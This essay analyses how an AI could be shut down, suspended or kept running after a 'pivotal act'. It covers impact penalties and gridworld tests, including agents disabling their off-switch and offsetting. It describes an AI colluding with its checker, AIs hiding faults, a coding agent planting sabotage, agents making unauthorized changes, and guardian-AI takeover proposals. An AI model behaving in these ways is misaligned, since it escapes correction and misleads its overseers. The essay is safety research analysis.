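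A second AI might help people review the plan for a pivotal act. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but can fairly easily judge a possible bug that another language model points out. Reviewers could check the plan the same way, provided the second AI reports what it finds. Yudkowsky doubts that a sufficiently capable one would. In his example, one AI designs a nanotechnological system and hides in it the code for a new superintelligence, which will divide the universe between that AI and the one checking the design. The checker sees the code, accepts the bargain and approves the design.

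Checking is still worth doing, because even a poor check will find some faults that would otherwise need repair afterwards. But unless Christiano is right about plans as well as chips, the operators will have to begin the act without knowing everything it will do.

### Why a stored AI is worth more than an erased one

If some faults will appear only later, the group would like to postpone any irreversible decision until it has seen them. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for dams, forests and pollution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much the wilderness is worth. They showed that preserving it has extra value if people will learn more later, even for people who don't mind risk.

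The numbers in this example are invented. A dam is worth 6, and an untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances. If people have to decide now, the valley is worth 5 on average and they should build the dam. But suppose they will know the valley's value in a year, and waiting costs nothing. They can then keep the valley if it is worth 10 and build the dam if it is worth 0:

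0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

Waiting is worth 8 and building now is worth 6, so they should wait, even though the dam looked better when they compared the averages. The difference of 2 is the *quasi-option value*, the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD explains that it arises only when people are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and they have a chance to learn more.

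A group deciding whether to erase its AI meets all of these conditions. It doesn't know whether the act had a hidden fault, it can't restore the AI once every copy is gone, and it will learn more over time. Erasing the last copy is like building the dam. If the group later discovers that the brain scans are deteriorating, it can use that information only if it still has something that can repair them.

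Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that in a choice between developing all of a piece of land and none of it, the value of waiting can't exceed the value of the information itself. (Some of his conclusions change when people can develop part of the land.) For a stored AI, this means that keeping it has no option value if nobody is looking for faults, or if the first sign of one comes too late for anyone to wake the AI. The option value also tends to shrink, because after twenty uneventful years the group has less left to learn about the act. A thief could still steal the copy, however. This is a reason to store the AI for some years and then erase it.

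Storage also has a downside, which the valley example left out. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning if people preserve the land, from the net value of preserving it when they can learn. If waiting a year meant a loss of 1, the quasi-option value would still be 2, but the net value of waiting would be only 1. The net value is the one that matters for the AI, because a large benefit from learning wouldn't justify storage if thieves were likely to get the copy.

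The same reasoning doesn't automatically favor keeping the AI running. If a running AI escapes its operators' control, they may never regain it, which is at least as irreversible as erasing a file. Suspending the AI keeps repair possible and exposes people to this danger only when they restart it.

### A worked comparison

The decision can be written as a short calculation. Its numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured any of them.

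Let p be the chance that the act has a hidden fault, and L the cost of that fault if nobody repairs it. Unaided people could repair a share h of the cost, and people with the AI could repair a share a. After a permanent shutdown, the expected cost of hidden faults is p × L × (1 − h). If the AI stays, it is p × L × (1 − a). Staying therefore gains

p × L × (a − h).

Staying also adds the risk that people lose control of the AI or that its operators misuse it. Let q be the extra chance that either happens, and M the harm if it does. Staying is the better choice only if p × L × (a − h) is greater than q × M, the expected harm it adds.

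Suppose p = 0.2, a = 0.8, h = 0.3 and M = 10L. The gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × L = 0.1L and the cost is q × 10L, so the two are equal when q is 1%. If the AI runs for ten years, that is about 0.1% a year. The group should therefore keep the AI running only if it expects less than about one disaster in a thousand years of operation.

The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Case | Gain from staying | Break-even q |
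|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.10L | 1% |
| People can repair more themselves (h = 0.7) | 0.02L | 0.2% |
| A hidden fault is more likely (p = 0.5) | 0.25L | 2.5% |
| A disaster with the AI is 100 times as costly as the fault (M = 100L) | 0.10L | 0.1% |
| A disaster with the AI costs the same as the fault (M = L) | 0.10L | 10% |

The last row describes an act that fails to remove the original danger, so that another group's AI later ends the world. The hidden fault is then about as bad as losing control of the first AI, so a group can accept a much larger risk to guard against that fault. The foresight argument is most persuasive in this case. But people who worry most about rival projects also tend to be pessimistic about controlling their own AI. Yudkowsky compares an AGI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that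 keep it stable. Someone who agrees with him could easily put q above 10% over ten years.

Suspension lowers q because the AI spends most of the decade switched off. Suppose the operators wake it only if a fault appears, and then run it for one year. They will probably notice the fault later than a running AI would, so assume that a drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The gain is then 0.2 × 0.4 × L = 0.08L, and the group can accept a total q of 0.8%. At the earlier rate of 0.1% per year of operation, waking the AI adds a danger of 0.2 × 0.1%, or 0.02%. That leaves 0.78% for everything that could go wrong with the stored copy, such as theft.

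The year after a fault appears might be unusually dangerous, since people would badly need the AI and find it hard to refuse its proposals. But even if that year were ten times as dangerous, the danger from waking it would be 0.2%, well within the limit. With these numbers, suspension is better than permanent shutdown unless the stored copy is quite hard to protect.

So far the calculation has assumed that the fault was an honest mistake. If the fault came from the AI's own bad goals, the AI has no reason to repair it and may have reason to hide it. Suppose that in such cases the AI blocks every repair, including those that people could have made alone, so that a = 0. If half of all hidden faults have this cause, the average value of a falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The gain from keeping the AI running falls to 0.02L, and the break-even q to 0.2%. Once more than five-eighths of hidden faults come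 from bad goals, keeping the AI running raises the expected loss from them, even if q is zero.

*Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* expresses the hope that a first design needn't be perfect if its "reflection and self-correction" bring it to exactly the right place in the end. This is the best reason to think that an AI that stays running requires less foresight than one that shuts down. But an AI with the wrong goals would correct itself towards those goals, so its designers would still have to get something right at the start.

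Bad goals also raise p and q together, because an AI with bad goals is more likely both to leave a hidden fault and to escape control. A newly discovered fault is therefore some evidence that waking the AI would be dangerous. Before deciding whether to wake a suspended AI, its operators can at least read its logs and study the stored copy without running it. If the fault looks deliberate, they can leave the AI switched off.

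## Limiting side effects before the act

An AI that disturbs less while it works leaves less to repair after it stops. In the worked comparison above, that would lower p, the chance that the act has a hidden fault. An impact penalty lowers a plan's score the more the plan would change the world. It is meant to limit disturbance without a list of every possible kind of damage. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes low impact as covering the "do nothing else" part of an order, and warns that it is hard to formalize.

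### Paying for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with two small cases. In one, an agent has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Both agents will break something that they can't mend, but only the vase is an accident. A flat ban on irreversible actions would save the vase and forbid the omelette. A penalty can tell them apart, because the agent weighs it against the reward for the task:

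score at each step = r − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the world is from some baseline, and β sets how much that distance matters. The agent walks around the vase because the extra time reduces its reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase. It still breaks a few eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for the eggs.

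Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already applied the same idea to a whole plan, as U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ is the weight on impact. They capped u but not R, so that a large enough impact would always outweigh success at the task.

The designers still have to choose the baseline and how to measure distance. Both choices affect what the AI does once its task is over.

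### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the AI starts. This works if nothing but the AI changes the world. Krakovna and her team tested it in a gridworld, a tiny simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board represented a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish travels towards a hungry customer and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it interferes. Two of the three measures of distance from the baseline that they tried made the agent knock the dish off the belt, because a customer who eats the sushi changes the world irreversibly. A powerful AI with this baseline would have reason to stop everybody else from changing anything.

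The second is the *inaction* baseline, the world as it would now be if the AI had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which the AI never turned on. They suggest sending the start signal through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that this outcome has a real probability.

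*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third baseline, *stepwise inaction*. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state of the world, which includes the effects of its earlier actions.

### Measuring the distance

A simple measure of side effects is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. However, the penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more with no further penalty.

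Krakovna's team proposed *relative reachability* instead. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it can never arrive. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline, then

d(s; s′) = the average, over every state y, of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The agent therefore incurs a penalty for each state that has become harder to reach than it would have been. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box down into a corner, from which nobody could retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Suppose pushing it into the corner makes 40 of 100 states unreachable and pushing it to the right makes only 10 unreachable (these figures are invented, and ignore travel time). The distances are then 0.4 and 0.1, so the agent has a reason to take the longer path. The simple measure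 gives 1 for both pushes. In the experiment, agents that used the simple measure pushed the box into the corner, while agents that used relative reachability did not.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, generalizes this. The designers give the agent a set of extra goals that it never actually pursues. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could expect under extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. If ∅ means doing nothing,

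Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Here R is the task reward, λ is the weight, and Scale is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which keeps the units from mattering. The extra goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner's team generated them at random, and in one of the gridworlds five were enough to make the agent careful. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal is linked to the ability to achieve many others. For example, breaking expensive factory equipment makes it harder to manufacture almost anything.

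They tested the method in five gridworlds, each with a different side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The agent passed if it avoided the side effect and, where it could do so safely, finished its task.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
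|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, but penalizing only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

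The off-switch column shows why Turner's team penalized gains in ability as well as losses. If the agent does nothing, somebody will switch it off, and then it can't pursue any goal. Disabling the switch leaves it more able than in the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't apply. Krakovna's team found the same pattern, and added that penalizing gains can also obstruct changes that people want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline but, unlike Turner's team, penalizes only harmful changes.

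### Putting the vase back

The vase failures are most relevant to an AI that acts once and leaves. In Krakovna's version, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the game lasts 20 steps. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an agent that rescues it is penalized for deviating from that baseline for as long as the vase survives.

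Suppose that it pays 1 point per step (the experiment tuned the actual weight). If the agent lifts the vase off on the first step and leaves it there, it pays for the other 19:

50 − 19 = 31.

If it puts the vase straight back and lets it smash three steps later, it keeps the reward and pays much less:

50 − 3 = 47.

Researchers call this *offsetting*. In this game, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance. An agent penalized using relative reachability (the version that counts travel time) and the inaction baseline scored 0.

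A pivotal act is a rescue of the same kind. Yudkowsky thinks that if the first group's AI does nothing, another group's AI will kill nearly everyone, so in the inaction baseline nearly everyone is dead. An AI that melts the GPUs and collects its reward would then be penalized for every further day that humanity survives. It could reduce that penalty by rebuilding the chips and giving them to the most reckless project it can find before shutting down as ordered.

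The AI's makers might try to prevent this by ending the penalty when the AI shuts down. The AI could then escape the penalty by shutting down promptly, without undoing anything. But it also wouldn't be penalized for anything that went wrong later, when nobody could ask it to repair the damage. If the makers extended the penalty past the shutdown to cover that damage, the AI would again have a reason to undo the act before shutting down, or to leave behind a subagent to undo it.

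The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. It penalizes the AI for melting the chips when it melts them. After that, the baseline is a world without chips, so rebuilding them would count as a new change and be penalized too. All the distance measures in Krakovna's experiment passed the vase test with this baseline.

Cleaning up also counts as a change, so if the nanomachines are still spreading after they have melted the last chip, the AI would incur a penalty for dissolving them. One remedy is to penalize the AI for the machines' whole future when it releases them. The AI forecasts what would happen if it released them and then did nothing more, and compares this with a forecast in which it does nothing from the start. Krakovna's team call these forecasts *inaction rollouts*. They define "doing nothing" as having the same effect as being switched off, so for an AI that is about to shut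 down, the first forecast describes the world it will leave behind. Releasing machines that dissolve by themselves would incur a lower penalty than releasing machines that wait for an instruction. This would give the AI some reason to prefer plans that can be aborted, or at least plans that don't need it afterwards.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline in the middle of a task. In Krakovna's example, an agent is driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so it gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. An AI whose half-finished act would end in disaster without constant steering could likewise do a great deal of damage without extra penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another reference point, which Kosoy proposed in 2021: an agent that always delegates to a human. This would work better for the car if the human can drive.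 But Kosoy's proposal concerns how well an agent performs, and nobody seems to have tested it as a baseline for impact.

Attainable utility preservation has a further problem when an AI is supposed to switch itself off. An agent that has stopped can't pursue any of its extra goals, so the penalty for stopping is the full weight λ. In Turner's gridworlds, the run ended when the agent reached its goal. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. But if the operators are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing also leads to shutdown, so the agent incurs no penalty for accepting it and a large one for avoiding it. Turner's team wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't seek it. Such an agent suits a group that plans to suspend its AI by hand better than one that expects the AI to end its own run.

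### Language-model agents

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every possible state with every other, which is feasible only in toy environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) described impact measures as still limited to simple environments such as gridworlds, mainly because they require observable states.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, by comparing the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. Low impact is one of four safety goals that he ranks above the task, with weights far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh them. He proves his results for a simplified model and reports no experiments. An AI with this ranking would presumably refuse a pivotal act unless its designers exempted the act from the penalty.

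Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, did run experiments. They replaced the extra goals with scores from weaker overseers, such as smaller language models. Each overseer rates an action and a cautious alternative, and the difference between the two ratings counts against the action. The weight λ adjusts itself. If the designers will tolerate failure in a share α of cases, then after each action

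new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and a step size η of 0.3, one failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015.

They tried this on 300 programming problems, using a coding agent told to plant security holes about half the time. Without the penalty, the system solved 29% of the problems and delivered a sabotaged program in 55% of cases. With a 5% target, sabotage fell to 5.0%, but the system solved only 14.3% of the problems, barely more than the 12% it solved by always choosing the cautious option. The tradeoff was much better in a text adventure game that rewards unethical choices, where a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

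This is progress beyond gridworlds, but λ is learned from failures, and a group performing a pivotal act may not survive its first failure. Overman and Bayati say the method is less well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also needs a cautious option that is known to be safe.

Current agents still make changes their users didn't authorize. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, which was used instead of a baseline. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change that wasn't on the list, such as canceling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, and it fell to 4.1% when ambiguous requests, where the agent guessed instead of asking, were excluded. The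 test didn't measure how harmful the unauthorized changes were. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer releases have since replaced.

A different approach leaves the agent's goals alone and changes its tools. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* proposes putting a layer of software between an agent and the services it uses, so that its emails become drafts and its deletions go to the trash until somebody approves them. According to the essay, some things still can't be undone, such as a message that people have already read or an action that sets off others elsewhere. Melting the world's chips would also be irreversible, and its knock-on effects would be enormous.

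### An act that is meant to be large

According to Arbital, a successful impact penalty would make an AI not want to carry out larger-scale plans. A pivotal act is by definition such a plan, so a penalty that works seems to forbid it. If the designers weaken the penalty until the AI will perform the act, the penalty may no longer restrain anything else.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Let success be worth 1, and let melting the GPUs have an impact of 1,000 however the AI does it. A gentle plan adds 1 unit of side effects and has a 90% chance of success. A rough plan adds 20 units and has a 95% chance. The scores are

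gentle: 0.90 − 1,001μ

rough: 0.95 − 1,020μ.

The AI will act only if one of these scores is above zero, which requires μ to be below about 0.00093. But the gentle plan scores higher only if 19μ is more than 0.05, so μ must be above about 0.0026. A penalty weak enough to permit the act is therefore too weak to make the AI choose the gentle plan.

If the designers exempt the intended 1,000 units, the scores become 0.90 − μ and 0.95 − 20μ, and every weight between 0.0026 and 0.9 now gives the right answer. So impact penalties can still work despite the objection, but somebody has to specify which changes are intended.

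Intended effects are hard to separate from side effects in the GPU plan. The designers intend to melt the chips and disrupt rival projects, but they don't intend hospitals to fail. If they exempt only the melted chips, the AI is penalized for every laboratory that falls idle, and it could reduce the penalty by showing the laboratories how to train on ordinary processors. If they exempt everything that follows from the loss of the chips, the AI isn't penalized for the hospital failures. To exempt only the effects they intend, they would need to know most of the consequences in advance.

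Armstrong and Levinstein saw the general problem and proposed several ways of allowing one wanted effect. The crudest is to start with a very large μ and reduce it gradually until the AI does something useful. They don't consider this especially safe, because a million small reductions might produce nothing and the next might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. There may also be no useful range, because even the news that an AI had acted could change the world a great deal.

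Their other proposals depend on how they measure impact. They describe the world by millions or billions of readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty R is then the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any set of readings. Let X mean that the AI is on, ¬X that it is off, and V a set of readings. To exempt a message O that the AI sends, they compare only worlds that contain the same message:

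R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

The AI can then affect the world only through the message. The message itself remains just as dangerous, as they point out, because it could contain a design for self-replicating machines.

They can also exempt a result. In their example, the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and people later announce that it outperformed all the others. A random choice would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the same announcement. The AI has to keep the world similar to one in which people got lucky with a random choice, so it can make a good outcome more likely but can't rearrange the economy to produce it.

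This works only if the result could plausibly have happened without the AI. It is hard to see how every GPU on Earth would stop working by luck. The most likely explanations might be a nuclear war or somebody else's AI, and an AI that had to make the world look as if one of these had happened would be free to cause terrible damage. The brain-scanning plan is a better candidate, because a world in which people built a good scanner unaided might otherwise be quite ordinary.

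One of their proposals uses two AIs. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and people want to aim a laser at it. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each AI is designed to consider only worlds where the other is switched off, and is penalized for its impact in them. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has almost no impact, and the penalty doesn't stop either AI from supplying one. In reality both are on, so the laser hits. If Alice hid something dangerous in her coordinate, or escaped, that would have an impact even with Bob switched off, so her penalty still rules it out.

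This gets a large effect out of two low-impact systems, but only when people can divide the act into parts and specify each part exactly, which is easy for a coordinate but not for half the design of an unknown machine. The method also fails if either AI can observe its surroundings, because Alice would see evidence that Bob was on and her behavior would become undefined. So neither AI could stay to look after the result.

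### Harm that arrives late

Even with the right exemption, the designers have to decide how far ahead the agent should look when it calculates the penalty. In Turner's off-switch test, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it compares disabling the switch with waiting only one step, waiting seems to lose the agent almost nothing, since it could still disable the switch on the second step. The penalty for disabling it immediately is then 1. If the comparison were with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 250 at the experiment's settings. An agent that didn't look further ahead disabled the switch, while the agent that passed the test used rollouts to the ninth step.

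Nine steps were enough on a small board, but Krakovna's team noted that comparing the two forecasts at one chosen moment misses anything that happens later. They replaced the single comparison with a sum over all future steps, in which later steps count for less. If each step counts for 99% of the one before, a permanent harm that begins after K steps has 0.99^K of the weight of the same harm beginning now. With daily steps, a harm that begins in two years has less than a thousandth of the weight. The AI would then have reason to choose a plan that ruins everything in two years over one that does minor damage today.

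The designers could count all years equally, but the AI would still have to forecast them. Armstrong and Levinstein want it to ignore changes that it can't predict. In their example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter goes on to swing a close election. It would be absurd to hold the AI responsible for the result. But the same rule excuses any harm that the AI honestly fails to foresee, and those are the harms that make shutting it down risky. The AI also calculates the penalty from its own estimates, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what would happen if it modified the part of itself that makes them. A low penalty therefore means that the AI expects to do little damage, and the operators would still have to find out whether it was right.

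## Whether a single intervention can last

The effects of a pivotal act can wear off even if the act has no hidden faults. Yudkowsky requires a pivotal act to prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later. He expects that two years after the first group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five more groups will be able to build one. If the first group's AI has shut down by then, something else has to prevent those five groups, and any later ones, from doing so.

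### Why a weak AI would not be enough

The choice between shutdown and oversight would matter much less if an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform the act. Its operators could erase it or leave it running as they liked. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal weak act" and argues that none exists, because it would have to meet three conditions at once:

- The AI is *passively safe*, which means that it is harmless because it is weak, whether or not its designers got its goals right.
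- The act stops every other AI from destroying the world a year later.
- People can't already do the same thing without the AI.

A sponge is passively safe, as Yudkowsky points out, but it doesn't stop a rival lab, and neither does a language model that posts well-argued science on social media. The rival doesn't want to be stopped and is about as capable as the people who want to stop it. If those people can't find a way themselves, they need an AI that can, and Yudkowsky thinks any such AI is too powerful to be passively safe.

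Yudkowsky doubts that abilities separate neatly enough for a group to build an AI that excels in one field and is helpless in all the others. For example, a system trained to drive red cars well will also be able to drive blue cars.

He does describe an imaginary case in which a weak act might work. Suppose aliens offered to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-checkable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach. A fairly shallow AI that had memorized huge numbers of proof patterns might find the proof and so save the world. But nearly all of the effect would come from the superintelligence the aliens supplied. A weak act can have an enormous effect only if a small input can trigger something powerful that already exists, and nobody has found anything like that in the real world.

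Yudkowsky relies on a general reason to expect no weak act, and on people having looked for one and not found it, which falls short of proof. The general reason is less persuasive if there are few rivals, or if they all depend on one thing that a modest AI could deny them. But if he is right, any AI that can perform a pivotal act is also dangerous to leave running.

### Acts that need upkeep

Melting every GPU once only delays rivals unless something keeps people from rebuilding the chips, and the delay could be short. Suppose the act destroys a share s of the world's AI chips, and manufacturers then double the remaining stock every year. The stock returns to its old level after

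log₂(1 / (1 − s)) years.

If the number of chips doubles every year, recovery takes 3.3 years after an act that destroys 90% of them, 6.6 years after one that destroys 99%, and 10 years after one that destroys 99.9%. The one-year doubling time is invented, and recovery would be slower if the AI also wrecked the factories, but leaving a tenth as many chips would still add only a fixed delay.

Software sabotage would probably do much worse. In an online discussion of pivotal acts, a sceptic cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Its makers aimed it at one kind of machine in an environment they knew well, and the sceptic estimated that it destroyed perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. If a worm destroyed the same share of GPUs, chip manufacturers would replace them in about eight weeks. GPUs also come in many models and run under many systems, and companies keep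 spares in storage, where a worm can't reach them.

Another participant had suggested that the AI could release nanomachines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate, and otherwise do almost nothing. The AI could then shut down and leave the machines to enforce the ban. A critic replied that any real pivotal act would turn the AI's makers into a world government backed by an AGI, which would be very hard to do safely. The critic thought the nanomachines were a cute idea but expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU.

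The plan seems hard to repair. If the machines look for a particular kind of circuit, engineers will design a different one. If the machines attack anything that computes above a certain speed, they will destroy a great deal that people need, and somebody may eventually build a fast computer out of living cells that the rule doesn't cover. The machines could keep up only by working out what the engineers were trying to do and revising their definition to match. They would then amount to an AI standing guard, and the original AI would have shut down in name only, leaving a subagent in charge. If nobody can eradicate the machines, the operators can't switch them off either, so they couldn't abort the plan once the machines had spread.

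The AI can make a guard unnecessary by destroying people's ability to rebuild. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, imagines an extreme version called "reversion". An AI's robots raze the cities and remove every trace of modern technology, while an engineered pandemic reduces humanity to about 100 million people and kills everyone who knows any science. The robots then dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear explosion vaporizes the last of them along with the AI. This delays rebuilding by more than a thousand years without a ban, because the survivors have no technology or scientific knowledge to restrict.

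Reversion is the only case here in which the AI is gone and the effect lasts for centuries. It also kills about 99% of people. Yudkowsky said he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and reversion would fail even that standard. The effect would also not be permanent. Tegmark thinks people would eventually either return to high technology or die out, perhaps when an asteroid arrived that they could not deflect.

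### Acts that change who solves the problem

The brain-scanning plan only has to keep fifty uploaded researchers running until they solve the problem, so it doesn't have to hold rivals back for centuries. At 10,000 times normal speed, a thousand years of work takes the researchers about five weeks.

Five weeks of upkeep is far easier to arrange than a thousand years of it, but the uploads still need electricity, cooling, spare parts and protection from anyone who wants to stop them. If the AI has shut down, ordinary people have to provide all of this. The uploads also depend completely on whoever controls the computers, who can pause, copy or alter them.

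One objection is that the uploads might come too late. Hardware that can run human minds at such speeds can presumably also run an AI more capable than a human, so rivals might have dangerous AIs before anyone could run the uploads. A participant in the online discussion suggested having a second limited AI design a factory for much faster computers, which only the first group would own. The participant thought that understanding the brain well enough might then be the harder part, and considered the whole scenario a bit silly because it assumes that one lab has such a large lead.

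The uploads also have to act on whatever they work out. They might build an aligned AI to take over protecting the world, or they might conclude that nobody should build one and enforce a ban themselves. Either way, the plan can last because something much more capable than ordinary people can still act after the first AI has stopped.

### An AI that stays for a stated purpose

If lasting protection requires ongoing judgements, a group could openly give the AI the job of making them and limit that job in advance. Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny" that would guard humanity for up to 200 years. Tegmark described a "gatekeeper" whose only purpose is to prevent rival superintelligences. The honorable AI plan, posted online in late 2025, relies on an AI that promises to stop all AGI projects for 1,000 years and then leave.

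| Proposal | Who can correct the AI | What ends its role | What enforces the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | People can argue that it has misread its goals, but it decides whether they are right | It hands control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Its own goals |
| Gatekeeper | Nobody | Nothing | There is no ending to enforce |
| Honorable AI | Nobody, once its makers release it | It leaves after 1,000 years with half the universe | Its promise |

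All three are therefore much closer to sovereigns than to task AIs.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) wanted an AI Nanny to delay the Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human intelligence transforms the world, until people understood how to make it go well. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would control a worldwide surveillance system and a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technology and help abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death.

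To keep the Nanny in check, Goertzel gives it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It also has to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

That last goal is the closest the Nanny comes to human oversight, and it gives people a right to argue with the Nanny but no power to overrule it. Goertzel admits that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded, and then misinterpret everything else. He offers only "Oops" in response to the possibility that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny started, when nobody could undo the mistake.

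The planned ending also has problems. The Nanny hands control to a more intelligent AI, so people don't get it back unless that AI gives it to them. Goertzel suggests relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries if nobody has worked out how to build a suitable successor after 200 years. If somebody works it out after 20 years, he says people would have to wait for the other 180. But an order to hand over "within 200 years" would seem to allow an earlier date.

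The Nanny must also prevent any technology that threatens its work, such as a more intelligent AI. So it has to distinguish its intended successor from a dangerous AI, and Goertzel's sketch doesn't include a test for this. A Nanny that was slightly too strict could reject every candidate, and people would have no way to remove it. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's later journal paper, also considers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever, which would never hand over control.

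Goertzel sees no reason why the Nanny would abandon its goals. He thinks that people who expect power to corrupt it are mistaking a fact about human psychology for a law of intelligence. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs would tend to seek resources and power, but Goertzel says this applies mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no equals. This doesn't seem right. Mickey's broomstick had no competitors either, yet it kept working to become slightly more certain that the cauldron was full. A Nanny that follows its original goals perfectly could still want more control to be surer of achieving them.

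According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a broader objection, suggesting that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably shares human values. Goertzel's case depends on the opposite claim, that a Nanny is significantly easier to build. He has a point about self-improvement, because a Friendly AI has to keep its goals while redesigning itself and the Nanny is forbidden to redesign itself much. But the Nanny's makers would still have to specify what counts as a dangerous technology, a misinterpretation and an action that most people would oppose, and get all three right before a system they couldn't recall took over the world's robots.

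Goertzel accepts that setting up the Nanny would "sort of" need a world government. Either the leading governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now, or one group would have to install it without asking anyone else. He therefore concedes the objection to lasting bans, but defends the Nanny by comparing it to government, which he considers odious but necessary.

### The gatekeeper

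The gatekeeper has far fewer duties. Tegmark describes it as a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another one, interfering as little as necessary. Its designers would design this goal to persist as the AI improved itself. It would watch for rival projects using the least intrusive surveillance it could find, and escalate only if it had to. It might begin by spreading the idea that people should govern themselves without superintelligence. If researchers went ahead anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work.

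A single goal leaves the gatekeeper's designers less to specify, but "as little as necessary" is still hard to define. Tegmark suggests that the gatekeeper could use nanotechnology to erase the researchers' memories of their progress. In one sense this would disturb society very little, since hardly anyone would notice, but many people would call it a serious assault. The gatekeeper can also never be certain that nobody is secretly working on a rival, so it always has a reason to watch a little more closely. How far it went would depend on how its designers weighed interference against risk.

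Tegmark gives the gatekeeper no end date. He imagines supporters who like that people would stay in charge of their own future, and critics who say the gatekeeper would permanently cut off humanity's potential. If spreading life through the cosmos requires a superintelligence, people might never leave the Solar System. Conn (2017) summarizes the result in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* as a world full of robots slightly less intelligent than people, in which technological progress is "forever stymied".

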